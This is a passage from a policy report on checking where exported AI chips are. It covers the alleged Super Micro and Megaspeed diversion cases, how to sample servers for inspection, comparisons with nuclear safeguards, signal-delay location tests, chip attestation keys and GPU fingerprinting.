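If the allegations are true, the two visits were far from independent. Different organisations made them about four months apart, but both could be shown the same replicas, which would have passed a label check each time. The August audit was also not fully independent of the people it was meant to check, since a co-founder of the manufacturer, Super Micro, was allegedly directing the scheme. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, Company-1 had also become one of Super Micro's fifteen largest customers, so Super Micro had a commercial interest in a clean audit.

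### The visits to Megaspeed

Nvidia had a similar conflict of interest when it inspected Megaspeed, its largest customer in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, when Megaspeed was suspected of diverting chips, Nvidia said it had visited the company's sites and found nothing wrong. Press reports later described a gap of about 50,000 between the number of processors Megaspeed had imported and the number Nvidia had counted.

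The statement and the gap in the count can both be accurate. Every chip that Nvidia's staff saw could have been genuine and in its proper place while the others were somewhere they did not visit. An inspector who checks the machines on the floor against the records will find machines that should not be there. To find missing machines, the inspector has to start with the company's purchase records and ask to see each item, or a random selection. Financial auditors test stock in both directions for this reason.

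Government investigators also looked at Megaspeed, but made no public finding on where the chips were. Commerce Department agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and it then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Officials can list a company if they judge that it poses a risk, without proving diversion in court, so the listing does not show that Nvidia's visits missed diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has established that the rack found in Shanghai came from it. The case does show that an inspector's report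 of finding nothing wrong is weak evidence unless the inspector also publishes how many chips should have been there and how many were.

### What a random sample can find

Nobody can open every server at a large site, so inspectors take a sample. Suppose a share *f* of the servers are fake, an inspector picks *n* of them at random, and each check has a probability *r* of recognising a fake. For a large stock, the chance of finding at least one fake is

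*P* = 1 − (1 − *fr*)ⁿ.

If 20 per cent of the servers are fake and the inspector checks 20 of them with a perfect test, the chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. If each check recognises a fake only one time in ten, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the inspector reads only labels, and the labels on the fakes look right, the chance is zero however many servers the inspector checks.

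| Share fake | Chance that a check recognises a fake | Chance of finding one in 20 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 99% | 14 |
| 20% | 10% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 100% | 18% | 299 |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 2,995 |
| Any | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

A good test on a few machines is worth more than a poor test on many. If a fifth of the stock is fake, 14 checks with a perfect test are about as likely to find at least one fake as 149 checks with a test that detects only one fake in ten.

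Even the 33 per cent is optimistic, because it assumes that each check is an independent chance to spot a replica. If the replicas all come from the same workshop, an inspector who is fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the rest. Suppose "one time in ten" means that one inspector in ten can recognise this kind of replica and the other nine never do. The chance of detection after 20 checks is then about 10 per cent, and more checks barely raise it.

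The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses which machines to check. If a fifth of the servers are fake, a host who can steer the inspector to the real ones will reduce the chance of detection to zero. In the warehouse that prosecutors describe, steering would hardly have mattered because the real servers were gone, and one perfect check of a single replica would have been enough to detect the substitution.

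### A stronger inspection

In a better inspection, the inspector gets the list of serial numbers from the manufacturer, not the buyer, before the visit, preferably including those of the chips inside each server. On arrival, the inspector draws a sample from that list, using random numbers the host cannot predict, and asks to see those machines. A host who cannot produce a machine within an hour or two has to explain where it is.

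Short notice leaves less time to bring in equipment or prepare it. Prosecutors say people had to unbox and relabel replicas before the December visit, which suggests that they knew about it beforehand. Short notice matters less if the fakes are already in place, as they allegedly were in August, because inspectors who only read labels would have accepted them even on a surprise visit.

The inspector should open some of the servers and switch them on. Opening a server shows whether it is an empty case and lets the inspector count the accelerators. The inspector needs to count all of them, because a genuine server may start normally with half its accelerators missing. Switching the server on shows whether it works, and its software will list the type and identity of each chip. A replica could be built to display a false list, so a stronger test is to have each chip sign a fresh challenge during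 the visit.

Running servers to test them is easy in a working data centre but harder in a warehouse, because an eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts and needs cooling. An inspector could still run one or two at a time, or take a sample to a site with enough power. Long storage is also worth asking about, because a company that has paid billions of dollars for servers loses money every month they sit in boxes.

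Seals and cameras can help preserve an inspector's count between visits. A seal on a crate or rack shows whether someone has opened it, though it can't prevent them from doing so. A camera records who came and what they carried out. If the seals are intact and the recording has no gaps, the next inspector can rely on the earlier count and test only a small sample. In the Super Micro case, surveillance footage happened to capture what the December visitors were apparently not meant to know.

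Seals suit stored equipment better than equipment in use. At the rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians would replace about 45 chips a year in a cluster of 10,000, almost one a week, and each repair could break a seal. They also open servers to replace fans, cables and memory. The operator would have to log every opening, keep the removed parts and have someone reseal the machine. Without those records, the inspector would face frequent false alarms, and a dishonest operator could blame any broken seal on maintenance.

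### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors already combine these methods. A state that has accepted IAEA safeguards reports how much nuclear material it has at each facility. Inspectors compare the reports with the facility's own books, count the items, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send a few samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras cover the periods between visits. Under the standard agreement, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and at least a week's notice for most other sites. It may also make some inspections unannounced. States that have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a later and stricter agreement, must let inspectors into a wider range of places, usually on 24 hours' notice and sometimes on two hours' notice.

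The IAEA also decides beforehand how large a loss it needs to detect. For plutonium the reference amount is 8 kilograms, roughly what one bomb would take. Inspectors can then work out the sample they need. If a site has *N* items, *D* of them are false or missing, and the inspector will accept a chance β of missing them all, the sample with a perfect test is about

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)).

Suppose a site has 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers, and the inspector accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing a loss. To detect the loss of 1,000 chips, or 125 whole servers, the inspector has to check about 300 servers. Detecting the loss of 16 chips, the size above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration, means checking about 9,700. The designers of an inspection regime would need to choose a threshold before they could estimate the cost of inspections.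 Export officials who worry about shipments of thousands of chips can use far smaller samples than inspectors who have to account for single racks under a treaty.

Chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material in some ways. Plutonium gives off radiation that a detector can pick up through the wall of a container, whereas a server that is switched off emits nothing distinctive. Chips are in commercial use in many buildings, and their owners' customers expect privacy. An inspector also cannot tell which remote customer controls a chip by looking at it in its rack. Other differences make inspection easier. Chips can be counted and identified individually, unlike the powders and liquids in a nuclear plant, where small measurement errors can conceal a real loss. Inspectors can also tolerate small discrepancies, because a single missing chip is far less dangerous than a missing bomb's worth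 of plutonium.

IAEA and BIS inspections differ more in their legal basis. IAEA inspectors work under agreements that states have signed, while BIS officers need permission from a company and its government. Even the IAEA could miss what a state had not declared, as it did in Iraq. Better counting at known sites would not by itself reveal chips held elsewhere.

### Trackers in shipments

An inspector who arrives months after delivery may find that the servers are gone, whereas a tracker can show the movement as it happens. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some AI chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included servers made by Dell and Super Micro. One source said that a 2024 shipment had trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers.

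Unlike an inspection, a tracker does not need the buyer's cooperation, and the buyer cannot prepare for it. If its signal goes from Malaysia to a Chinese port, investigators have a reason to follow the shipment and evidence that may help them prosecute. But the signal gives the position of the tracker, which may no longer be with the chips. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a logistics firm repacked the servers before sending them on, so a tracker in the original packaging might have stayed behind. A lost signal is also ambiguous, because the battery may have run out or a building may be blocking the signal. A tracker's arrival at the right address is therefore weak evidence that the chips are still there.

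Reuters described trackers as a tool for selected shipments under investigation, and they would be hard to use more generally. Once buyers expected a tracker in every crate, the devices would lose the advantage of secrecy, and honest customers would object to undisclosed transmitters in their data centres. A hidden tracker would also look like espionage between states that have agreed to verify each other's chips. The seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use avoid this problem because both sides know about them and can examine them.

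### Cost and sovereignty

Thorough inspections take time that BIS officers do not have. An officer who makes 135 checks a year has less than two working days for each, including travel and paperwork. If opening and starting a server takes half an hour, a sample of 300 servers takes 150 hours, about a week for a team of four. The problem could have become much worse in China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. The approved chips would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers, while BIS selected 174 exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit in fiscal year 2024.

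Inspections are cheap compared with the goods. The fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $151.9 million to hire 290 special agents and at least 40 more control officers, according to Mondaq, or around $460,000 a post. That is less than the price of two servers at the $264,000 each declared for the Hopper-type machines shipped to Shanghai Kezhan. The operator would also lose little. If chips rent for $3 an hour, an operator that took 300 eight-chip servers out of service for an hour each would forgo about $7,200 in rent. The loss would be higher if removing one server interrupted a training run across thousands of others, so it would be better to inspect idle machines or wait for planned maintenance, provided the operator could not use the delay to choose the sample.

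The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has claimed that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. This is a poor argument for more inspections because the agents he referred to build legal cases, while control officers visit buyers. Most of the fines also come from a few large settlements. In 2025, a $95 million penalty against the design-software company Cadence made up almost nine-tenths of the administrative penalties in BIS's annual report. A better argument is that inspections keep chips from being diverted, though nobody has measured how many.

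Sovereignty is a more serious difficulty than cost. Governments dislike having another country's officials search buildings on their territory, and a company may fear that inspectors will learn its trade secrets or its customers' identities. The usual solution is to get consent in advance. A seller can write a right of inspection into the contract, or BIS can make it a condition of the licence, and the Chip Security Act also includes an audit option. Officials from the host country could carry out the visit jointly with BIS, or an independent auditor could do it for both governments. Nuclear agreements partly address the same concern by letting a state object to individual inspectors and letting operators cover sensitive equipment, as long as the inspectors can still do their work. In a chip inspection, the operator could hide screens and customer names but would have no say in which machines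 the inspector opened.

This kind of consent lasts only as long as the buyer wants something from the seller. A cloud company that hopes to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to let inspectors in, but it has much less to lose by refusing if it has received its last shipment or its government has told it to refuse. BIS can then only rate the chips "unverified" and block future sales.

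## Measuring location by signal delay

A visit shows where chips were on one day. Delay-based location verification could repeat the check every hour without anyone travelling. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message over the internet and measures how long the reply takes to arrive, called the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so this time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Researchers developed most versions of the method to check where cloud companies kept their customers' data. In April 2024, Brass and Aarne proposed it for AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

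### From delay to distance

A single test has four steps:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and works out the round-trip time.
4. The server checks the signature to confirm that the expected chip's key produced it.

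The number has to be unpredictable, or someone could prepare the reply beforehand and send it early, making the chip seem closer than it is. Only the server's clock matters, since it records both times. Like other uses of attestation, the test depends on the key staying secret. A later, unsigned design memo with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds that most accelerators cannot connect to a landmark by themselves, so the machine's ordinary processor has to handle the connection and pass messages to the accelerator for signing.

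Suppose the chip is at distance *d* and the round-trip time is *t*. In that time the signal covers at least 2*d*, at no more than the speed of light *c*, so 2*d* ≤ *ct* and

*d* ≤ *ct*/2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. Light in glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so the usual allowance is 100 km per millisecond. A strict bound uses the higher figure because part of the path might be a radio or laser link, which carries signals at almost the full speed of light. A verifier who assumed fibre all the way would then underestimate how far away the chip could be, and might wrongly clear it.

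For example, suppose an owner declares a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark in Singapore.

| Chip's true location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply by fibre | Fastest reply physically possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

If the chip replies in 5 ms, it is within 750 km of Singapore, so it cannot be in Shanghai or anywhere else in mainland China. If it replies in 45 ms, the bound is 6,750 km, which includes Shanghai. The slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is in Shanghai, whether it is in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network, or whether someone is holding back the reply.

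Even the 5 ms reply does not confirm the declared address. It shows only that the chip is within 750 km of the landmark, an area that includes Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra.

### Combining landmarks

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle. Suppose a second landmark, in Penang, gets a reply in 3.5 ms. That puts the chip within 525 km of Penang and excludes Singapore, which is about 590 km away. The Indonesian city of Medan still lies inside both circles. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 0.6 ms, the chip is within 90 km of it. Malaysia is the only country with land in that circle, so this nearby landmark identifies the country, which the two distant ones could not do together.

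Verifiers can draw smaller circles if they give up the physical guarantee. The design memo suggests first timing messages between landmarks that are a known distance apart. The verifier then fits a curve that gives a likely maximum distance for each delay, chosen so that about 95 per cent of the observed pairs fall within it. About one pair in twenty will therefore exceed that maximum even when nobody is cheating. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a further step in which a program searches for the position that best fits all the distance estimates. These estimates can help an agency decide whom to investigate, but only the strict physical bound can rule out a location.

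### The Japan and China case

Brass and Aarne distinguished two tasks. Locating a chip anywhere in the world, with no idea where to look, takes many landmarks and careful statistics. Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is simpler. The circle around a landmark only has to stop short of the border, so a reply clears the chip if

*ct*/2 < *D*,

where *D* is the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory.

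Brass and Aarne illustrated this with real network measurements. In their first case, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Signals took an average of 4.665 ms one way between data centres in the two cities. Signals in fibre travel 200 km per millisecond, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. That circle excludes China but includes part of North Korea, though Brass and Aarne thought it extremely unlikely that a chip there could reply so fast, given the country's poor internet links. In the second case, the company resells the chip to a Chinese firm that installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the distance limit to 4,848 km, so officials cannot rule out China and have a reason to investigate.

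The first result depends on assuming that the signal travels at fibre speed. At the full speed of light, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. That wouldn't rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the honest owner would fail the strict test. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so a direct fibre would take 2 ms, and the rest of the delay comes from the route and the equipment along it. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, but Brass and Aarne deliberately left one out to make the example work.

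After some experiments with real network delays, IAPS judged that nearby machines might fail the strict test more than half the time. This is a rough impression, not a measured false-alarm rate, and the actual rate would vary a great deal with where the landmarks are.

Developers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so it needed no purpose-built network of landmarks. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, also cites working H100 prototypes. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary, and Transformer gives no accuracy figures for it. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but a regulator would also need to know how often the result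 is right. Nvidia's optional location software works on the same principle, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

### Measured accuracy

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements, taken on rented Nvidia accelerators to check where they were. For a B200, a Blackwell chip, the researchers used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices with registered positions. One of the 169 devices that responded reported a reply too fast to be possible from its registered position, so the researchers discarded its result. The other 168 put the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within 79 km of it at fibre speed, or about 119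 km under the strict bound.

Accuracy was worse where landmarks were sparser. Alpay and Alpay could place an older V100 only within 270 km of its declared site, although they again ruled out every decoy. When they tested a machine in Sofia, they got times for 30 of 48 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. They ruled out distant cities such as Tokyo and New York by timing alone, but needed the machine's network registration to exclude Reykjavik, some 3,700 km from Sofia.

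These results probably overstate how well the method works. The machines' operators had no reason to interfere, and the decoys in the Sofia test were all thousands of kilometres away, so nobody tested whether the method could tell one country from its neighbour. For the B200, Alpay and Alpay timed replies from an open network port on the machine, not signed replies from the chip, so the times left out any delay from signing.

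Other researchers have reported similar accuracy for ordinary computers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) located them within 100 km across much of the area tested. *GeoFINDR* (2025) reached an accuracy of 22.1 km at best, in tests where the cloud provider misstated the machine's location. The design memo cites work with a median error below 100 km as accurate enough to tell whether a chip is still in its permitted country. That seems too optimistic for small countries. A median doesn't show how large the errors are in the worst half of the results, and an agency mostly needs to know how often a compliant chip near a border will appear to be on the other side.

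### How many landmarks, and where

Estimates of the number of landmarks differ because they serve different purposes:

| Source | Area | Landmarks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | World | Several dozen at most | Ruling out restricted countries |
| Transformer, citing IAPS | Near major data centres worldwide | 100–500 | A working verification network |
| AI Frontiers | World | Under 500 | Good accuracy everywhere |
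| Design memo | Europe | 80 | Position within 100 km |
| Design memo | United States | 450 | Similar precision |

A few dozen landmarks could be enough to rule out restricted countries, because most of the world is far from them. Sydney is more than 7,000 km from China, so the 45 ms reply that was useless in Singapore would rule out China if a landmark in Sydney received it. Seoul is only about 40 km from North Korea, so a landmark there would need a reply within just over a quarter of a millisecond to rule that country out. IAPS therefore proposes several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, but up to one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia.

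Where to put landmarks depends on network connections as well as distance. The design memo proposes putting them in countries that import many AI chips, and in data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers. Some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add delay, so a landmark rented from one of them may seem farther from the chip than it is.

Placing the landmark very close to the chip can give high precision. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, notes that one such device could serve as the landmark for another. The device could also measure the delay itself and reveal only that it was in an allowed area. The chip would then have to authenticate the landmarks. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location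 Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a private data centre could otherwise impersonate them.

Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, described to the same publication a system in which neighbouring machines keep contacting each other. The system shows that the machines are still together but not where they are. An inspector who had confirmed one machine's position could use the system to check the rest of the hall, as long as nobody moved the whole group.

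### Why honest replies are late

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km apart, that could travel 11,050 km, passing through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. In its data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, which is too long to rule out any place on Earth. The average round trip between Seoul and Bratislava was slightly shorter, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

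Deliberately slowing a chip's replies enlarges the area where it could be. AI Frontiers suggests that a suspiciously large area would alert regulators, but some chips whose owners are honest would have equally large areas because their providers use indirect routes. To tell the two apart, a verifier can time replies from other machines on the same network or ask the provider how its traffic travels. If only the AI chips are slow, the delay is much harder to attribute to routing.

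Processing also adds delay, because the message has to pass through a network card and the machine's software before the chip can sign it. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest possible processing time. If it subtracted the average, a chip that responded faster than average would appear closer than it is.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes bypassing the machine's software by building a 5G radio into the same package as the chip. In simulation, the spread between the fastest honest reply and a cut-off that 99.9 per cent of honest replies would meet was 39.28 ms on ordinary 5G and 2.60 ms on a version designed for low delay. Each millisecond of spread allows about 100 km of error over fibre, so a chip could be roughly 3,900 km farther away than permitted on ordinary 5G, or 260 km on the low-delay version,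 and still answer in time. The simulation had only one device and no other traffic. The design would need a separate 5G cell at each site and would not work for chips already sold, which have no such radio.

Repeating the test is a cheaper way to improve the estimate. Congestion can only delay a reply, so the fastest of many replies gives the tightest valid bound on the chip's distance. The design memo recommends about 20 measurements in a row, then further rounds over hours or days before treating the result as suspicious. If an honest chip failed half its tests because of random congestion, its chance of failing 20 in a row would be about one in a million. If it failed because its provider sent every message through another country, it would fail every time. Repetition therefore corrects for congestion, but correcting for a bad route requires a better-placed landmark.

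Repeating a delay test cannot establish which side of a border a chip is on if the chip is close to that border. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru both have large data centres and are separated by a strait about a kilometre wide. A signal's round trip across the strait adds about 7 millionths of a second, far less than the ordinary variation in reply times. A delay test could show that a chip was near the strait, but officials would need a visit or some other evidence to know which country it was in.

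### Compromised landmarks

The bound is only as reliable as the landmark that reports it. Someone who controlled a landmark could make a distant chip pass the check by recording a time shorter than the real one. A landmark inside a restricted country would improve accuracy there, but the country's authorities could get physical access to it. IAPS suggests protecting landmarks with locked racks and servers that can run only the software they need.

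A verifier can also require several independently run landmarks to agree before it clears a chip. If a false report makes one landmark's circle too small, that circle may not overlap with the others, which reveals an error. Alpay and Alpay found their misplaced measurement device in much this way. BFT-PoLoc is designed to keep its estimates accurate when a minority of landmarks are dishonest. Neither approach helps if someone controls most of the landmarks near the chip.

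Published attacks on delay measurement have shifted a machine's apparent position by hundreds of kilometres, so IAPS does not expect the method to stop every determined opponent. IAPS still favours adopting it, and compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. The comparison is fair for commercial smugglers, because the method would raise their costs, but it is weaker for a treaty, where a state might need to deceive the verifier about only one large site.

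### Why not use satellite positioning

GPS is an alternative that can locate a receiver to within a few metres, but its signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and a data centre's walls and metal equipment tend to block them. Existing AI chips also have no GPS antenna, and designers are reluctant to give up space on a chip for one.

The more serious objection to GPS is security, because civilian signals are unencrypted and a receiver may be unable to distinguish them from imitations. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used fake GPS signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. A GPS receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust the report, whereas with signal delay the landmark makes the measurement.

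Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast signals with a digital authentication code, and the design memo suggests using them as an extra check near borders. The data centre would need an antenna with a view of the sky, probably on the roof. A genuine signal would show where the antenna was, but someone would still have to establish that the chips were in the building below.

### What silence means

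A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. In the Super Micro case, a lack of replies from Company-1's servers would have looked normal, because they were supposedly in storage.

Chips in legitimate use can also fail to reply. Firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, and the B200 that Alpay and Alpay rented did not respond to ordinary pings, although nobody was hiding it. Some owners keep sensitive clusters off the internet. A diverted cluster can train models without an outside connection, so its new owner loses nothing by never replying.

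A chip's failure to reply is stronger evidence of diversion when honest owners' chips rarely go silent. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips and none of those 1,000 reply, while 5 per cent of the other 99,000 are also silent on a given day. Only 17 per cent of the 5,950 silent chips are then diverted. Suppose officials give owners a week to reconnect their chips, and 95 per cent of the silent honest ones come back. Inspectors would then have about 1,250 chips to look for instead of 5,950, and 80 per cent of them would be diverted.

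This only works if owners must keep their chips reachable. Under the design memo's proposal, they would configure their networks for the tests and report when they resell or retire a chip. A limit on how long chips may stay in storage would close the gap that Company-1 allegedly used. For chips that don't respond, BIS could also adapt the random check that Avellar and Grunewald propose. The agency would list chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose cluster is offline for good reasons could comply easily, and the short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

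A stricter scheme would disable chips that stop responding. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, each successful test gives the chip a short lease, and the chip stops computing when the lease runs out. An honest chip that missed one test would lose at most one lease period of computing and restart after its next success. The verifier would flag a chip for investigation only if it missed at least 9 of its last 1,000 tests. If an honest chip misses one test in a thousand at random, the chance of a false alarm in any 1,000 tests is about one in a million. The real rate would be higher because a network fault could cause nine misses in a row.

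Leases would remove the advantage of keeping a diverted chip offline, but they would also let an outside party halt a customer's computing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that such a power could create new security weaknesses, whereas checking a chip's location does not. A rule that triggers an inspection when a chip doesn't respond avoids this risk, but BIS needs enough inspectors and the owner's government has to let them in.

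## Checking that the right chip answered

The distance bound applies to whatever device sent the reply, which may not be the chip the exporter sold. If an owner could leave a substitute that answered correctly at the declared address, every delay test would pass while the real chip ran in another country. The verifier therefore needs a reply that only one particular chip can produce. Nvidia's recent chips can produce one using a secret key. Researchers have also begun to identify chips by small manufacturing differences, which would remain even if someone copied the key.

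### Keys and certificates

In a delay test, the chip signs a fresh random number, called a challenge, with its secret key. Three more steps link that signature to a particular genuine chip:

1. During production, the manufacturer fuses the secret key into the chip. A matching public key can check signatures made with the secret key but cannot produce them.
2. The vendor issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.
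3. The verifier checks the vendor's signature on the certificate and then the chip's signature on the reply, which also covers a record of the chip's firmware and settings.

The secret key is supposed never to leave the chip, so nobody should be able to copy it the way they could copy a serial-number label. The verifier also doesn't have to trust the host, the ordinary computer that contains the chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for facilities that protect valuable AI models, includes this independence from the host in its definition of remote attestation. Independence from the host is essential in export control because the owner under suspicion also controls the host.

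Nvidia offers attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of features that keep a customer's data private while a chip processes it. The company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says Nvidia introduced these features with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and continued them in Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Rubin generation, in which a rack of 72 accelerators can work as a single protected unit. Chips from before Hopper, such as the A100 and V100, do not have these features.

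A Hopper or Blackwell chip can attest only if its host has an Intel or AMD processor with matching security features and somebody has switched the protected mode on. Support also varies by product. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes covered Hopper chips, the B200 and one server card, the RTX PRO 6000 (NVIDIA, 2025). Alpay and Alpay point out that many accelerators for rent, especially consumer and workstation models, give the customer no access to vendor attestation. A government that wanted to rely on these keys would have to require owners to buy compatible hosts and keep the feature available.

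For chips that support attestation, most of the work is already done. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay tests based on attestation as highly effective and estimate that officials could put them into practice in about a year. The effectiveness rating is reasonable for export control, where most opponents are commercial, but it depends on the key staying inside the chip.

### What Nvidia's protection leaves out

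Nvidia's white paper says the design addresses software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens in on the connections between components. It lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, so it does not guarantee that the key is safe from everyone.

This limit makes sense for the product Nvidia is selling. A bank that rents an H100 wants to protect its data from other customers, intruders and the cloud company's staff, none of whom are likely to take the chip to a laboratory. In export control, the same feature has to protect an outside verifier against the suspect, who owns the chip and can keep it out of the verifier's sight for years.

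*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who have reverse-engineered parts of Nvidia's system and others who have demonstrated practical, low-cost breaks of confidential computing. Smugglers may still be unable to do in a warehouse full of chips what researchers did in a laboratory. If each chip has its own key, copying one key compromises only that chip, so someone diverting 1,000 chips would have to repeat the work 1,000 times.

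A copied key would do more harm than a missing reply. A missing reply gives officials a reason to look for the chip, but a substitute with a copied key would pass every test, so nobody would visit to check.

A chip maker could also make any device look genuine by issuing a false certificate, so a foreign government using this evidence has to trust an American company and its suppliers. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with features built into chips. They propose research on scanning finished chips to check their layout against the published design, and warn that states may have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

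### Fingerprinting individual chips

No two chips are physically identical, even from the same production line. A program can turn these differences into a hardware fingerprint by running a task whose result depends slightly on the chip's physical details. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using these fingerprints instead of keys in delay tests.

Their program runs a race inside the chip. An accelerator has many processing blocks that work in parallel; an H200 has 132. Each block reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The first block to reach the counter reads the lowest number, the next reads a number one higher, and so on. The order depends on tiny differences in timing, which vary from chip to chip. The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into one long list of numbers, the fingerprint.

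To compare two fingerprints, the verifier adds up the absolute differences between their entries to get a distance. For example, if two toy chips with three blocks each have the fingerprints (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), the distance is |2 − 0| + |0 − 2| + |1 − 1| = 4. Two runs on the same chip should give a smaller distance than runs on different chips, though not zero, because each run contains some noise.

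Someone could easily record a fixed fingerprint and send it again later. Tee and Happel therefore start each run from a seed, a number that determines which part of each block a round uses and how long that part waits. In a separate test with 8 chips and 16 seeds, they confirmed that different seeds produce different fingerprints on the same chip. Before the chip is sold, the manufacturer or verifier would record its fingerprints for a large stock of secret seeds. After the sale, each test would use an unused seed from that stock.

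For the main experiment, Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and used the other two as tests. They matched each test run to the nearest registered fingerprint, then repeated this for the different ways of dividing the runs.

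| Test | Correct chip identified | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

This is a good result for a program that needs no change to the hardware, especially as the chips were all the same model, which makes the task harder. But the trials came from only 24 chips and two seeds, and the interval for paired runs is about as wide as 240 independent trials would give, so it probably understates how much the accuracy could differ on other chips. Even if the interval is right, it allows an error rate of 1.5 per cent, or 1,500 errors in a single check of 100,000 chips.

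The experiment was also easier than a verifier's task, because every test run came from a chip in the register. A substitute missing from the register would still have a nearest match in it, so the verifier needs a maximum distance beyond which it rejects a reply. If the maximum is too strict, the verifier will reject genuine chips when measurements are noisy, and if it is too loose, it will accept substitutes. Tee and Happel show that distances between runs on the same chip are well separated from distances between different chips, though runs on the same chip occasionally vary widely. Their accuracy figures do not give the rate of either error for any maximum distance.

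Registration could take a long time too. Daily tests over five years would use up 1,825 seeds. With eight registration runs per seed, as in the experiment, and 2.9 seconds per run, each chip would need almost 12 hours of measurement before sale. Hourly tests would raise that to nearly 12 days. A better program might need fewer runs, but Tee and Happel expect large numbers of chips to require more, because telling more chips apart probably takes more fingerprints from each.

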